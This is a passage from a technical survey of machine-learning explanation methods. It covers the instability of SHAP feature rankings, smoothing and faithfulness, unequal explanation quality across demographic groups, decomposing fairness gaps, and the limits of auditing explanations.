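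The 68% includes every dataset with at least one unstable pair of features anywhere in the list, and a pair was unstable if at least three of the 20 models differed from the rest. It therefore does not mean that the most important feature changed in 68% of datasets, as the paper's introduction suggests. Datasets with more features have more pairs that could be unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. It also varied with the training settings, from 50% to 75% on eight datasets that the researchers retested.

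These figures come from boosted trees. The main evidence on neural networks is one small breast cancer dataset of 569 cases and 30 features. The table shows the number of feature pairs whose order flipped more than 10% of the time.

| What varied | Unstable pairs out of 435 |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees, retrained | 162 (37%) |
| Neural networks, retrained | 380 (87%) |
| Kernel SHAP on one network, 50 background records | 47 (11%) |
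| Kernel SHAP on one network, 200 background records | 18 (4%) |

The last two rows serve as a control and show that sampling noise in Kernel SHAP explains only a small part of the instability in the second row. Retraining changed what the networks relied on, or at least how SHAP divided the credit. However, networks trained on only 569 cases can differ a lot, and larger datasets may constrain them more.

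Caraker and colleagues also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, five times to judge the sentiment of film reviews. In ten sentences, they ranked pairs of neighbouring words by the attention each word received. The order was unstable for 14.5% of the pairs, although with only five runs, one model that differed from the rest was enough to make a pair count as unstable. When they added random noise to the attention weights instead of retraining, the figure was 88%, so the result depends heavily on how the alternative models are produced. They describe the experiment as preliminary, because attention weights are not SHAP values and the theorem's groups of correlated features do not correspond exactly to words.

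### Averaging over retrained models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose DASH, a method that gives up total rankings. It trains several models independently, averages the size of each feature's SHAP values over them, and reports a tie when the averages are too close to separate. They recommend at least 25 models for feature pairs that look unstable. For the models 3*a* + *b* and *a* + 3*b*, the average attributions at (1,1) are both 2, so income and savings tie.

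How many models are enough depends on the pair. Let Δ be the difference between two features' average importance over many training runs, and σ the standard deviation of this difference from run to run. If the differences are roughly normal, an average over *M* models puts the pair in the wrong order with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt M}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Keeping this below 5% requires

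$$M\ \ge\ 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Eleven models are enough if Δ is half of σ, but the lender needs about 120 if Δ is 0.15σ. The method reports a tie if the observed difference is less than 1.96 standard errors. A tie means that the features could not be ranked using these models, though a larger collection might still make it possible.

According to the paper's summary, averaging over 25 models brings the flip rate below 1%. In its detailed comparison on synthetic data, the rate fell from 16–19% to 3–4%, which is still a large improvement. The hardest pair in the breast-cancer data, two measurements of cell size, flipped 45% of the time with one model and 30% with an average over 25. The reported rate with 50 models is zero, but the researchers had trained only 50 models on this dataset, so there may have been only one average of that size to compute. By their own formula, this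 pair needs about 120 models.

Averaging also shifts the explanation from the particular model that rejected an applicant to what the training procedure tends to produce. If the lender deployed 3*a* + *b*, a tie between income and savings hides that this model gives income three times the weight. Caraker and colleagues accept this limit, and they advise reporting the deployed model's own SHAP values, with a warning about instability, for work such as debugging it. A tie is more useful to a scientist who wants to know which measurements predict a disease, because it prevents a conclusion that the next training run might reverse.

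### When smoothing makes an explanation more faithful

Averaging over nearby inputs, instead of over retrained models, can make an explanation steadier without retraining anything. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, examined what this does to faithfulness. Their measure of unfaithfulness, infidelity, compares the change in output that an explanation predicts with the change that actually occurs. If *I* is a random change subtracted from the input *x*, and Φ now stands for the explanation, then

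$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi,f,x)=\mathbb E_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\mathsf T}\Phi(f,x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Lower infidelity is better. In the loan example from the first section, resetting income to its average lowers the score by 5, resetting savings lowers it by 3, and resetting both lowers it by 6. Each feature is one unit from its average, so the predicted fall is the sum of the attributions of the features that are reset. If the three changes are equally likely, Integrated Gradients, with attributions of 4 and 2, has errors of −1, −1 and 0 and an infidelity of 0.67. Gradient times input, with attributions of 5 and 3, has errors of 0, 0 and 2 and an infidelity of 1.33. The lowest possible infidelity is 0.44, for attributions of 4.33 and 2.33. No pair of attributions reaches zero, because two attributions cannot represent the interaction between income and savings.

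As in the removal tests, the best explanation depends on which changes the tester chooses. If only one feature changes at a time, for example, the attributions 5 and 3 have an infidelity of zero. Yeh and colleagues prove that several familiar methods are optimal for particular choices. The gradient is optimal for tiny changes to single features, and the Shapley value is optimal for a certain distribution over groups of features. Low infidelity is therefore evidence of faithfulness only for the kinds of change tested.

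Yeh and colleagues measure instability by maximum sensitivity, which is the maximum change from the previous section, taken over all inputs within a chosen distance of the original. A constant explanation would score a perfect zero, so nobody should minimise this measure alone. They instead replace each explanation with a weighted average of the explanations for nearby inputs. SmoothGrad is a special case of this method. They show that moderate smoothing can lower both measures, and report that their modifications did so in most of their experiments.

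A model with small ripples shows how this can happen:

$$f(x)=x+0.1\sin(20x).$$

The output rises by about 1 for each unit of *x*, but the slope varies between 3 and −1. At *x* = 0 the gradient is 3, and half a ripple away, at about 0.16, it is −1. Averaging the gradient over one full ripple gives exactly 1 everywhere, so the maximum sensitivity within half a ripple falls from 4 to 0. If the tester lowers *x* from 0 to −1, the output falls by 1.09, while the raw gradient predicts a fall of 3 and the smoothed gradient predicts a fall of 1. Infidelity drops from 3.6 to less than 0.01 because smoothing has removed detail that was irrelevant to a change of this size.

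For a very small change, the result is the opposite. If *x* falls from 0 to −0.001, the output falls by 0.003, as the raw gradient predicts, while the smoothed gradient predicts only 0.001. The smoothed explanation is as steady as before but less faithful. Smoothing improves both measures when it averages away variation finer than the changes the user cares about, but it reduces faithfulness when the user cares about that variation. This may help explain SmoothGrad's mixed results in the tests by Kiourti and colleagues.

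## Comparisons of explanation quality between demographic groups

Most of the scores in the previous sections are averages over a whole dataset, and an average can hide a group for which the method works badly. Suppose a surrogate reaches the same decision as a lender's model for 95% of all applicants, and for 97% of those in a group that makes up 90% of the total. It then matches the model for only 77% of the other group, since 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 77 = 95. A loan officer who has come to trust the explanations from the majority's cases will also rely on them for the minority, where the surrogate gets the model's decision wrong for nearly one in four applicants.

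*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a diagnostic model that relies on irrelevant features such as the name of the hospital. The explanations for men show this, so doctors ignore the model and use their own judgement. The explanations for women wrongly attribute the predictions to fever and heart rate, so doctors trust the model and misdiagnose more women. This can happen even when the model is equally bad for both sexes.

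### Fidelity gaps on four datasets

Balagopalan and colleagues compared explanation quality between groups in four public datasets: incomes from a census (Adult), law students' bar exam results, deaths in intensive care, and reoffending by defendants. They compared the sexes in the income and intensive-care data, five racial groups in the law-school data, and two racial groups in the reoffending data. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression (a linear model) and a small neural network, without giving either the protected attribute. They explained both models with LIME, SHAP and two surrogates that approximate the model across the whole dataset: a small decision tree and a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature.

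If *F* is the average fidelity over everybody, $F_j$ the fidelity for group *j*, and *G* the number of groups, their two measures of unfairness are

$$\Delta=\max_j\,(F-F_j),\qquad \Delta^{\text{group}}=\frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{j<k}|F_j-F_k|.$$

The left measure is how far the worst-served group falls below the average, and the right measure is the mean difference between pairs of groups. In the lending example, they are 18 and 20 percentage points.

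The paper's summary reports gaps of up to 7% between groups and shortfalls of up to 21% from the average. The first figure understates the detailed results. It fits the LIME results for AUROC, a measure of how well the surrogate's scores separate the people the model accepts from those it rejects, whatever the cut-off. Measured by plain agreement with the model's decisions, the gaps between groups (in percentage points) were often larger:

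| Dataset | LIME, logistic regression | LIME, neural network | Decision tree, logistic regression | Decision tree, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2.4 | 20.6 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Bar exam | 1.5 | 12.2 | 2.8 | 7.4 |
| Intensive care | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

The gaps were mostly larger for the neural network, which is what one would expect when the surrogate is linear or very small.

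The majority group sometimes gets the worse explanations. With two groups, the worse-served group's shortfall from the average equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the better-served group's share of the data. For LIME on the income network, the shortfall was 6.9 points and the gap 20.6, so the better-served group was about a third of the data. Women make up about a third of the Adult records, so men got the worse explanations. For the two whole-dataset surrogates, the largest group had the lowest fidelity in seven of 16 combinations of dataset, model and surrogate.

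SHAP had no gap between groups when it used every feature. Completeness guarantees this, because it makes the attributions add up to the model's output for every person, so the result is not evidence that SHAP is fair. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues kept only some of the features, as people usually do to make an explanation readable. LIME's gaps also grew when it used fewer features.

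### How errors in a surrogate hide a disparity

An auditor with access only to the surrogate might compare its approval rates between groups. The theorem of Balagopalan and colleagues from the first section implies that the surrogate's demographic parity gap differs from the model's by the difference between the two groups' mean residuals (the surrogate's output minus the model's). If the model approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other, while the surrogate approves 55% and 45%, the mean residuals are −5 and +5 points. Their difference is −10, so the auditor sees a gap of 10 points when the model's gap is 20.

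A large fidelity gap doesn't necessarily distort approval rates, however. Suppose a surrogate matches the model's decisions for everyone in one group of 100 people, but in another group of 100 it approves 10 people the model refuses and refuses 10 the model approves. Its fidelity is 100% for the first group and 80% for the second, yet the mean residual is zero in both, so it reproduces the model's parity gap exactly. An auditor could use this surrogate to compare approval rates, but it would mislead 20 individual applicants. Reports of a fidelity gap should therefore include the signed errors too.

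### Attempts to close the gaps

Balagopalan and colleagues tried a more robust version of LIME based on Just Train Twice. It fits the surrogate once, finds the altered copies of the input that the surrogate gets wrong, gives them more weight, and fits it again. This method doesn't need group labels, which suits LIME because nobody knows which group an altered copy belongs to. For the neural networks, it reduced the AUROC gaps on three of the four datasets but not on the reoffending data, and a gap of 1 to 2 points remained on the income data.

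For the decision tree, they repeated records from the smaller groups until all groups were the same size. This did not consistently narrow the gap, and it substantially widened the gap for the logistic regression on the intensive-care data.

They also explained a fairer network, trained against an adversary, which is a second network trained to predict the protected attribute from the first one's predictions. On the law-school data, the decision tree's gap in agreement fell from 7.4 points to 0.8. Part of this fall came from the training data, which had equal numbers of passes and failures for the original network but not for the fairer one. Without that balancing, the ordinary network's gap was 3.9 points. To bring the parity gap close to 1%, the fairer network had to predict that over 99% of students would pass, and a surrogate can imitate such a model for every group without explaining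 anything.

Removing information about the group had a similar effect. When the researchers used only ten intensive-care features that individually carried no information about sex, the gaps in agreement fell to between 0 and 0.6 points. The decision tree's AUROC gap was still as high as 6.6 points, but the model predicted death for only about 3% of patients, which makes AUROC erratic.

### A simulated admissions officer

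To estimate what unequal explanations do to decisions, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an officer who admits law students with the help of a model and its explanations. The officer's chance of a correct decision depended only on whether the model was right and whether the explanation was good:

| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 92.8% | 90.0% |
| Model is wrong | 65.0% | 68.0% |

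The left column is based on an experiment in which people judged beer reviews with LIME explanations. The right column contains values the researchers considered reasonable. They set average fidelity at 85% and let fidelity for one sex fall up to 15 percentage points below that. The officer's decisions became less accurate for that sex, and the researchers estimate that the explanations would cause wrong decisions for more than 200 of about 60,000 yearly applicants.

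The effect is small relative to the gap that causes it. If the model is right 90% of the time and the explanations have a fidelity of 100% for one sex and 70% for the other, the table implies a difference of about 0.7 points in the officer's accuracy. The direction of the effect is also built into the table. It assumes that when the model is wrong, a good explanation is slightly harmful because a poor one is more likely to arouse suspicion. In the example by Dai and colleagues, an accurate explanation instead helps doctors recognise a bad model. The simulation cannot show which of these is realistic, so the question requires experiments with people.

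### Thirty significant differences out of 162

Matching the model's outputs is only one kind of explanation quality. Dai and colleagues compared groups on five scores. For linear models, they checked how many of the explanation's top five features were also among the five features with the largest weights. For all models, they added a little noise to every feature outside the top five and measured how much the output changed, since it should hardly change if those features are unimportant. They also measured stability under small changes in the input, consistency between repeated runs, and sparsity, which depends on how many features have an attribution above a threshold.

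They applied these scores to six methods (LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and MAPLE, which fits local linear surrogates) on three datasets covering credit, school performance and reoffending. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each dataset. Of the 162 comparisons, 30 (18.5%) showed a statistically significant difference between the groups.

| Method | Significant differences out of 27 |
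|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 9 |
| SHAP | 8 |
| Plain gradients | 6 |
| LIME | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 |
| MAPLE | 1 |

If no method treated any group differently, about five of the 162 comparisons would be significant at the 5% level by chance. This is fewer than 5% of 162, which is about eight, because each test compares only five averages for one group with five for the other, one pair for each random split of the data. With so few values, the possible results jump from *p* = 0.032 to *p* = 0.056. The 30 significant comparisons clearly exceed both numbers. But the comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same splits and models, and the splits draw on the same people. The results are good evidence that differences exist in these datasets, but they don't reliably show how common such differences are elsewhere.

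The ranking of the methods warrants even more caution, because five of the nine differences for Integrated Gradients concerned sparsity, and most of those may come from how the method counts contributions. In a linear model, a gradient gives every applicant the same weights, while Integrated Gradients multiplies each weight by the applicant's distance from the baseline on that feature. If the baseline is the average applicant and most applicants belong to one group, members of the other group will tend to be farther from it on more features, so their lists of reasons will be longer even though the model applies the same weights to everyone.

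SHAP is near the top of this table but had no fidelity gap in the study by Balagopalan and colleagues. These findings are compatible because SHAP's attributions always add up to the model's output, but they may identify the features that matter for small changes less well in one group than in another. A method can therefore have equal quality across groups on one measure but not on another. In half of the settings where Dai and colleagues found any difference, they found it on only one score.

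### Gender in language classifiers

Later work found much higher rates for text. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, tested six attribution methods on five language models, including BERT and GPT-2. The models were small by current standards, with at most about 355 million parameters. They used seven metrics to measure the explanations' faithfulness (by removing or partly masking words), stability and complexity. Of 5,040 runs, 72.4% showed a significant difference between male and female texts, and 54.8% showed a significant difference of at least a fifth of a standard deviation. A difference at that minimum is modest. If the scores are normally distributed, the explanation for a randomly chosen text from the favoured gender scores better than one from the other gender about 56% of the time.

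The methods hardly differed in how often they produced a difference of this size, from 49% of runs for Integrated Gradients to 60% for a version that also multiplies by the input. The difference in faithfulness often had the same direction for all methods on a given model, which Dhaini and colleagues take as a sign that the direction depends more on the model than on the method.

Groups are hard to compare mainly because their members differ in many ways besides the protected attribute. The GECO texts, from the GECOBench benchmark, avoid this problem by using 1,610 pairs of sentences that are identical except for gendered words such as "she" and "he". The model's task is to name the gender, either of all the gendered words or only of the sentence's subject, depending on the version. Because only those words distinguish the two labels, it is also known which words an explanation should identify.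 According to Dhaini and colleagues, the benchmark's creators used it to show that retraining parts of BERT can help explanations identify the right words.

Dhaini and colleagues compared their seven scores between the two halves of each pair, without using the answer key. Differences were most frequent on the GECO texts. They were rarer, though still common, on synthetic sentences about stereotypes and on descriptions of defendants, where gender affects the label but is not itself the label. For example, the scores based on partial masking differed significantly in fewer than 40% of runs on the defendant descriptions, compared with more than 95% on the GECO texts.

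To rule out bias from earlier training, they trained BERT and GPT-2 from random weights on the GECO texts alone. More than 80% of the runs still showed a significant difference, mostly in the same direction as before. They conclude that explanation methods themselves contribute to the disparities.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because a model can treat the genders asymmetrically even when the data are balanced. A classifier could learn the rule "female if the sentence contains *she* or *her*, otherwise male". Removing "she" from a female sentence would reverse the output, while removing "he" from a male sentence would not change it. A perfectly faithful explanation would therefore get very different removal scores for the two groups. Zhou and colleagues had already found that explanation methods do worse when a decision depends on the absence of a cue. The words are not quite symmetrical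 either, since "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", which might help explain why the direction of the difference persisted. Researchers could separate these possibilities by setting the model's weights by hand so that it treats male and female words identically, then checking whether any difference remains.

### Few examples, complicated boundaries and the method's own assumptions

Evidence is mixed on the most intuitive cause of unequal explanations, which is small group size. A small group gives the model fewer examples to learn from, and the model's behaviour for that group may be erratic and hard to imitate. When Balagopalan and colleagues retrained their models on data with equal numbers from each group, LIME's gap fell from 12.2 points to 6.7 for the law-school network and only from 20.6 to 19.1 for the income network, but it rose from 2.4 to 4.6 on the reoffending data.

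Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, varied the causes one at a time in simulated data. They created 20,000 records with two groups, trained logistic regressions and neural networks, and measured LIME's fidelity gap. These are the largest gaps they found for the neural networks:

| Problem in the data | Gap between groups (percentage points) |
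|---|---|
| One group supplies few of the training records | 1.6 |
| Training data cover only part of one group's range | 4.5 |
| A feature predicts the outcome differently in each group | 27.6 |
| The model lacks a feature that affects the outcome | 1.6 |

A group's small size alone did little harm to the quality of its explanations. The large gap arose when the groups followed different rules. In the most extreme setting, a feature had a weight of 0.5 for one group and −1.5 for the other, and the network did not receive group membership as an input. When it did, the gap was 5.9 points. Without that input, the simulated features still revealed much about group membership, so the network could probably reconstruct it in part and switch between the two rules. This produces a sharply curved function, which a linear surrogate approximates poorly.

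For logistic regressions, the gap in this setting never exceeded about half a point. Their predictions became more unequal between the groups as the rules diverged, but the models remained linear, so LIME could approximate them easily. Equally good explanations for both groups therefore do not show that the model works equally well for both.

The simulation results did not carry over well to real data. On the income data, Mhasawade and colleagues found that leaving sex out of the network reduced the gap from 7.8 to 6.7 points, and leaving out nationality reduced it from 8.3 to 7.0, whereas both omissions had increased the gap in the simulations. The paper's summary nevertheless describes the findings as consistent. The simulations show that a difference in rules can cause a large gap, but they do not identify the cause in a particular dataset.

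A complicated boundary for one group can arise even from a single formula. Take the loan score 3*a* + *b* + 2*ab* from the first section, where *a* is income and *b* is savings. Suppose everyone in one group has average savings, so *b* = 0 and their score is 3*a*. In the other group savings equal income, so the score is 4*a* + 2*a*². For incomes of −1, 0 and 1, a straight line fits the first group's scores perfectly. The second group's scores are −2, 0 and 6, and the best straight line misses one of them by 1.3 points, even if fitted to that group alone. More data would not help, because the error comes from assuming that a line is enough. Popoola and Sheppard call this cause an explanation-model mismatch.

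The method's settings also affect the fidelity gaps between groups. Balagopalan and colleagues varied how far LIME's altered copies spread around the input and found small gaps when the copies stayed very close or spread very widely, and larger gaps in between. At the widest spread, the surrogate gives so much relative weight to the nearest copies that it always matches the model's output for that person's input. Widening the spread could therefore close a fidelity gap without making the reasons any more accurate.

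### When a difference is a defect

Dai and colleagues hold that unequal fidelity and unequal consistency always indicate a fault in the explanation method. Unequal stability and sparsity may instead reflect the model accurately. If a model uses two features for one group and six for another, a faithful explanation has to be longer for the second group. Limiting every explanation to three features would make their lengths more equal but omit half the reasons for the second group. However, longer explanations take more effort to read, and the readers may be laypeople contesting a refusal.

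If repeated runs disagree more for women than for men, the disagreement comes from the explanation method, because the model did not change between runs. The model may make sampling harder for one group, but the remedy is still more sampling. Whether a gap in fidelity shows that one group gets worse explanations depends on the score. When a surrogate reports the wrong decision more often for one group, those people get worse information whatever the reason. A removal-based score is harder to interpret. If the model gives a typical member of one group a probability of 0.9 and a typical member of the other 0.6, removing the right features can lower the output by up to 0.9 in the first case but only 0.6 in the second. A tester could allow for this by comparing each explanation with a random ranking of the same person's features, or by planting the same cue in both groups and checking how often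 the method finds it.

Popoola and Sheppard propose comparing only people who are alike in the respects that should matter. If $E(X)$ is the explanation and $X_{\text{rel}}$ contains the features relevant to the task, their condition for groups *a* and *b* is

$$P(E(X)\mid X_{\text{rel}}=x,\,A=a)=P(E(X)\mid X_{\text{rel}}=x,\,A=b).$$

This condition allows one group to have longer explanations on average if its members have more complicated finances, but it requires that two applicants with the same finances get the same explanation. Applying it requires deciding which features are relevant, and whether it is met depends on both the model and the explanation method. If the model counts debt more heavily against one group, a faithful explanation will violate the condition, and a method that satisfied it would conceal that discrimination.

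Equal fidelity across groups is also a poor target on its own. A surrogate with 80% fidelity for both groups has no gap, but one with 95% for one group and 85% for the other is better for both. Balagopalan and colleagues expect such trade-offs and suggest choosing the explanation model whose lowest group fidelity is highest. A lender following this rule would pick the second surrogate and tell its loan officers about the 10-point gap.

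## Studies of whether explanations expose discrimination

A lender can publish explanations that are accurate and equally good for every group without revealing that its model disadvantages one group. Suppose a model approves everyone who lives in district A and refuses everyone else. If 80% of applicants in one group and 30% in the other live in district A, those are also the groups' approval rates, and the demographic parity gap is 50 percentage points. Group membership is not an input, so a faithful explanation attributes every decision to the district alone.

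This explanation is correct, but the disparity also depends on where the members of each group live, which an explanation of one decision does not include.

### Dividing up the disparity

If the two groups are the same size, the model approves 55% of all applicants. Relative to this baseline, living in district A contributes +45 percentage points and living elsewhere contributes −55, regardless of the applicant's group. The average contribution is 0.8 × 45 − 0.2 × 55 = +25 points in the first group and 0.3 × 45 − 0.7 × 55 = −25 in the second. The difference of 50 points equals the parity gap.

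Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, used Shapley values to divide a disparity among features in this way. For groups 0 and 1, their definition amounts to

$$\Phi_i = E[\phi_i(X)\mid A=0]-E[\phi_i(X)\mid A=1],$$

where $\phi_i$ is feature *i*'s ordinary attribution. Completeness then gives

$$\sum_i \Phi_i = E[f(X)\mid A=0]-E[f(X)\mid A=1],$$

because the baseline is the same for both groups and cancels out.

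The decomposition is more informative when several features matter. Suppose living in district A adds 60 percentage points to the chance of approval and having savings adds 40. As before, 80% of the first group and 30% of the second live in A, but only 40% of the first group have savings, compared with 65% of the second. The district contributes 0.6 × 50 = 30 points to the gap, and savings contribute 0.4 × (−25) = −10. The approval rates, 64% and 44%, show only the net gap of 20 points.

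Begley and colleagues measured how much each feature contributed to a model's accuracy and to the gap between the sexes in its predictions. They used the Adult census data, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Marital status contributed more than any other feature to accuracy and also contributed a lot to the gap. They then retrained the model so that its output no longer depended on sex. The contribution of sex fell to zero, as it should in a faithful explanation, but the contributions of marital status and family relationship rose. The two models agreed on more than 98% of the test records, and the parity gap only fell from 0.193 to 0.184. Someone who looked only at the attribution of sex would have wrongly concluded that the disparity was gone.

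An auditor has to know each person's group to compute the decomposition. Anyone with that information and the decisions can also calculate the total gap directly, so the decomposition is useful for showing which features produce the gap. The split between features is less certain than the total. When two proxies are correlated, retraining can move credit from one to the other, for the reasons that Caraker and colleagues proved. The decomposition also doesn't establish whether a feature such as marital status is a legitimate reason for a decision.

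Large contributions can cancel and sum to zero. When Begley and colleagues corrected the model to remove the gap, sex and family relationship almost perfectly offset the effects of marital status and the other features. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) addresses this problem by measuring unequal treatment from the distribution of the Shapley attributions, and also identifies the features responsible. In the savings example, this method would detect the effect of the district even if savings cancelled it completely.

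### Biased predictions in hate-speech detection

Online comments often name a group outright, so an attribution can at least point to the words that name it. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested whether attributions help to find biased predictions by models that label comments as toxic or harmless. They used comments that mention a race, gender or religion, and left out those with slurs because slurs can be good evidence of toxicity.

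To measure the individual unfairness of a prediction, they replaced the words for one group with words for another and recorded how much the probability of the predicted label changed. If the model gives a comment about a woman a 0.8 probability of being toxic and the same comment about a man 0.6, the individual unfairness is 0.2. They then explained the original prediction with 16 variants of common attribution methods and took the largest absolute attribution given to any group word. A method is useful for finding bias if this attribution is high where the individual unfairness is high.

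The best methods achieved high correlations across different models and kinds of bias. For BERT, the best was occlusion, which removes a word and records the change in output. For the language model Qwen3-4B, methods based on gradients did best. These methods produce several numbers for each word and have to combine them into one. Taking the square root of the summed squares (the L2 norm) worked much better than averaging the numbers. Wang and colleagues suggest that averaging fails because it depends on getting the direction of each word's influence right, whereas the L2 norm reflects only the size of that influence.

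A method's faithfulness did not determine how well it found biased predictions. One possible reason is that the usual faithfulness scores judge a method on all the words in a text, while this task requires it to be right only about the group words. Occlusion's success is also partly to be expected, because removing "woman" is similar to replacing it with "man". An auditor with a list of group words and access to the model could make the replacement directly, without an explanation. A comment written in a dialect used mostly by one group may contain none of the listed words. Both approaches would then miss the bias, just as an attribution of zero for group membership misses it in the district example.

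Explanations were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. The choice is difficult because measures of fairness disagree. For comments about race, Wang and colleagues retrained BERT with added copies of the training comments that had the group words swapped. Average individual unfairness fell from 3.2 to 0.5 percentage points, but the gap between groups in false alarm rates rose from 0.5 to 5.9 points, and the gap in the rates of missed toxic comments rose from 10.0 to 18.5 points. An explanation that correctly showed less reliance on group words would have favoured the model with the larger gaps in errors.

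They had more success using explanations during training, where penalising reliance on group words helped reduce bias. Explanations also identified biased predictions better than a language model's own judgement did. The largest model they tested had eight billion parameters. They left out models that reason in text before answering, because attributions for those models fell mostly on the intermediate reasoning instead of the comment. The results therefore provide little evidence about the many current systems that work this way.

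### When nobody can name the cue

Medical images contain no group words to look for, but networks can still predict race from them. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. On X-rays, the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The most obvious possible cues predicted race much less accurately, with body-mass index alone reaching 0.55. No single part of the body explained the result, and the networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

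Even a faithful heatmap would be of limited use here, because it shows where the evidence is but not what it consists of. If the cue is spread across the whole image, a doctor learns almost nothing about it from the heatmap. The study shows that information about race is available to networks trained to diagnose disease, but not that they use it. A hospital can find out whether its model serves some groups worse by comparing their error rates, which requires patients' recorded race but no explanation of the model's predictions.

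Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, found that researchers often expect more from explanations than this. They reviewed 175 articles and sorted the claimed benefits into seven types, such as helping people detect unfairness. They judged many of the claims vague, without a clear account of what fairness requires, or poorly matched to what explanation methods can do. The hate-speech study supports a fairly specific version of one claim, that some methods can identify predictions that depend on a known group word.

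### Fair reasoning as a condition on explanations

Popoola and Sheppard would judge a model's reasoning by the condition from the previous section: among people with the same relevant features, explanations must have the same distribution in every group. They add five requirements for a fair explanation system:

- Similar people in different groups get similar explanations.
- A person's explanation would stay the same if only their group changed.
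- The overall distribution of explanations is the same in each group.
- Acting on an explanation costs each group the same.
- Members of each group can understand, contest and use their explanations equally well.

According to Popoola and Sheppard, no existing metric measures the last of these. The third is stricter than the condition itself, which allows explanations to differ between groups if their relevant features differ.

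In the district example, whether the model passes depends on which features count as relevant. If the district is relevant, everyone in district A gets the same explanation regardless of group, and the model passes. Suppose instead that only income is relevant, and that it is unrelated to where people live. Among people with the same income, 80% of one group and 30% of the other then get an explanation in which living in A counts in their favor, so the model fails.

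Popoola and Sheppard also claim that post-hoc methods cannot certify this kind of fairness, and that data cannot establish it without causal assumptions. The second claim is too strong for the condition as they define it. An auditor can calculate the 80% and 30% from a record of each applicant's group, income and explanation. Causal assumptions may affect the earlier decision about which features are relevant, for instance if the auditor excludes features that group membership influences. After that decision, the main obstacle is the amount of data. Ten relevant features with two values each define 1,024 kinds of applicant, so 10,000 applicants in two groups provide an average of about five per kind and group.

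Their causal argument fits the second requirement better, because nobody can observe the same person in both groups. If group membership is an input and nothing else changes, an auditor can still run the model twice and compare the explanations. If other features would have changed too, the auditor needs causal assumptions. In the district example, the auditor would have to decide whether a member of the second group would have lived in district A if they had belonged to the first.

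The formal result behind the claim concerns explanation methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. It states that for any such method, some fair model and some unfair model receive the same explanations. Taken literally, this contradicts the definition, because if two models get the same explanation for every person, either both meet the condition or neither does. The proof sketch avoids the contradiction by assuming a model that behaves differently under audit than in use. This is a serious danger, but causal assumptions would not remove it. The result is best read as a warning that an auditor who assumes nothing about a model cannot certify it by querying it, because it may behave differently on untested inputs. The result does not apply to an auditor who can inspect the weights of the deployed model.

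### Auditors who cannot take the provider's word

The problems described so far arise even when the provider is honest. Researchers have also shown that providers can give explanations that mislead people about how a model decides. Several proposals would let outsiders check such explanations, but they require different kinds of access, which the law may or may not grant.

| Check | What the auditor needs |
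|---|---|
| Compare explanations with other people's decisions | A large random sample of cases, with their decisions and explanations |
| Choose inputs and ask for explanations | Unlimited choice of inputs, a known type of model, truthful answers |
| Compare decisions with known outcomes | Answers to chosen inputs, and a private dataset with true outcomes and groups |
| Rerun the search for counterfactuals | The model, code, random seeds and rule for choosing between results |
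| Verify a cryptographic proof | A provider that commits to one model and a declared procedure; the weights can stay secret |

### How many cases it takes to check an explanation

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study the auditor with the least access, such as a group of applicants who pool the letters they received. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that should hold in a region around one case. For example, a lender might explain a refusal by saying it refuses people with incomes of £28,000 to £32,000 and savings below £1,000. The auditor can test this rule on other applicants in the region. An explanation is bad if its rule is wrong for more than a chosen share γ of the people in its region. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations are bad.

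The difficulty depends on locality, λ, which is the share of the population in the smallest region. If a region contains one in 10,000 people, a sample of 5,000 will more often than not include nobody else from it, and the auditor cannot test the rule at all. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for every auditor there is a model with explanations of locality λ for which

$$n\le\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\varepsilon}}$$

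cases are too few, in the sense that the auditor's estimate is wrong with a probability of at least one third. Here ε is the larger of two error tolerances, $\varepsilon_1$ for the threshold γ and $\varepsilon_2$ for the share of bad explanations, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. They also describe an auditor for whom, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\varepsilon_1^2}$$

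cases are enough. For small tolerances, both bounds grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, so regions a tenth of the size need about ten times as much data.

Regions can become extremely small when there are many features. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres in *d* dimensions, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other answer on the inner and outer ones. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation over a ball around it is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most a share

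$$3^{1-d}$$

of the population. With 10 features, that is one person in about 20,000. With 20 features, it is one in more than a billion, so no realistic sample would contain a second person from the region.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that explanations for complex models with many features are trustworthy, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. However, their nested spheres are an artificial case, and although they argue that explanations of images are similarly local in practice, they did not measure the regions. They also accept that some explanations for ordinary tabular data can be checked. Their analysis does not cover SHAP because SHAP does not define a region or a rule.

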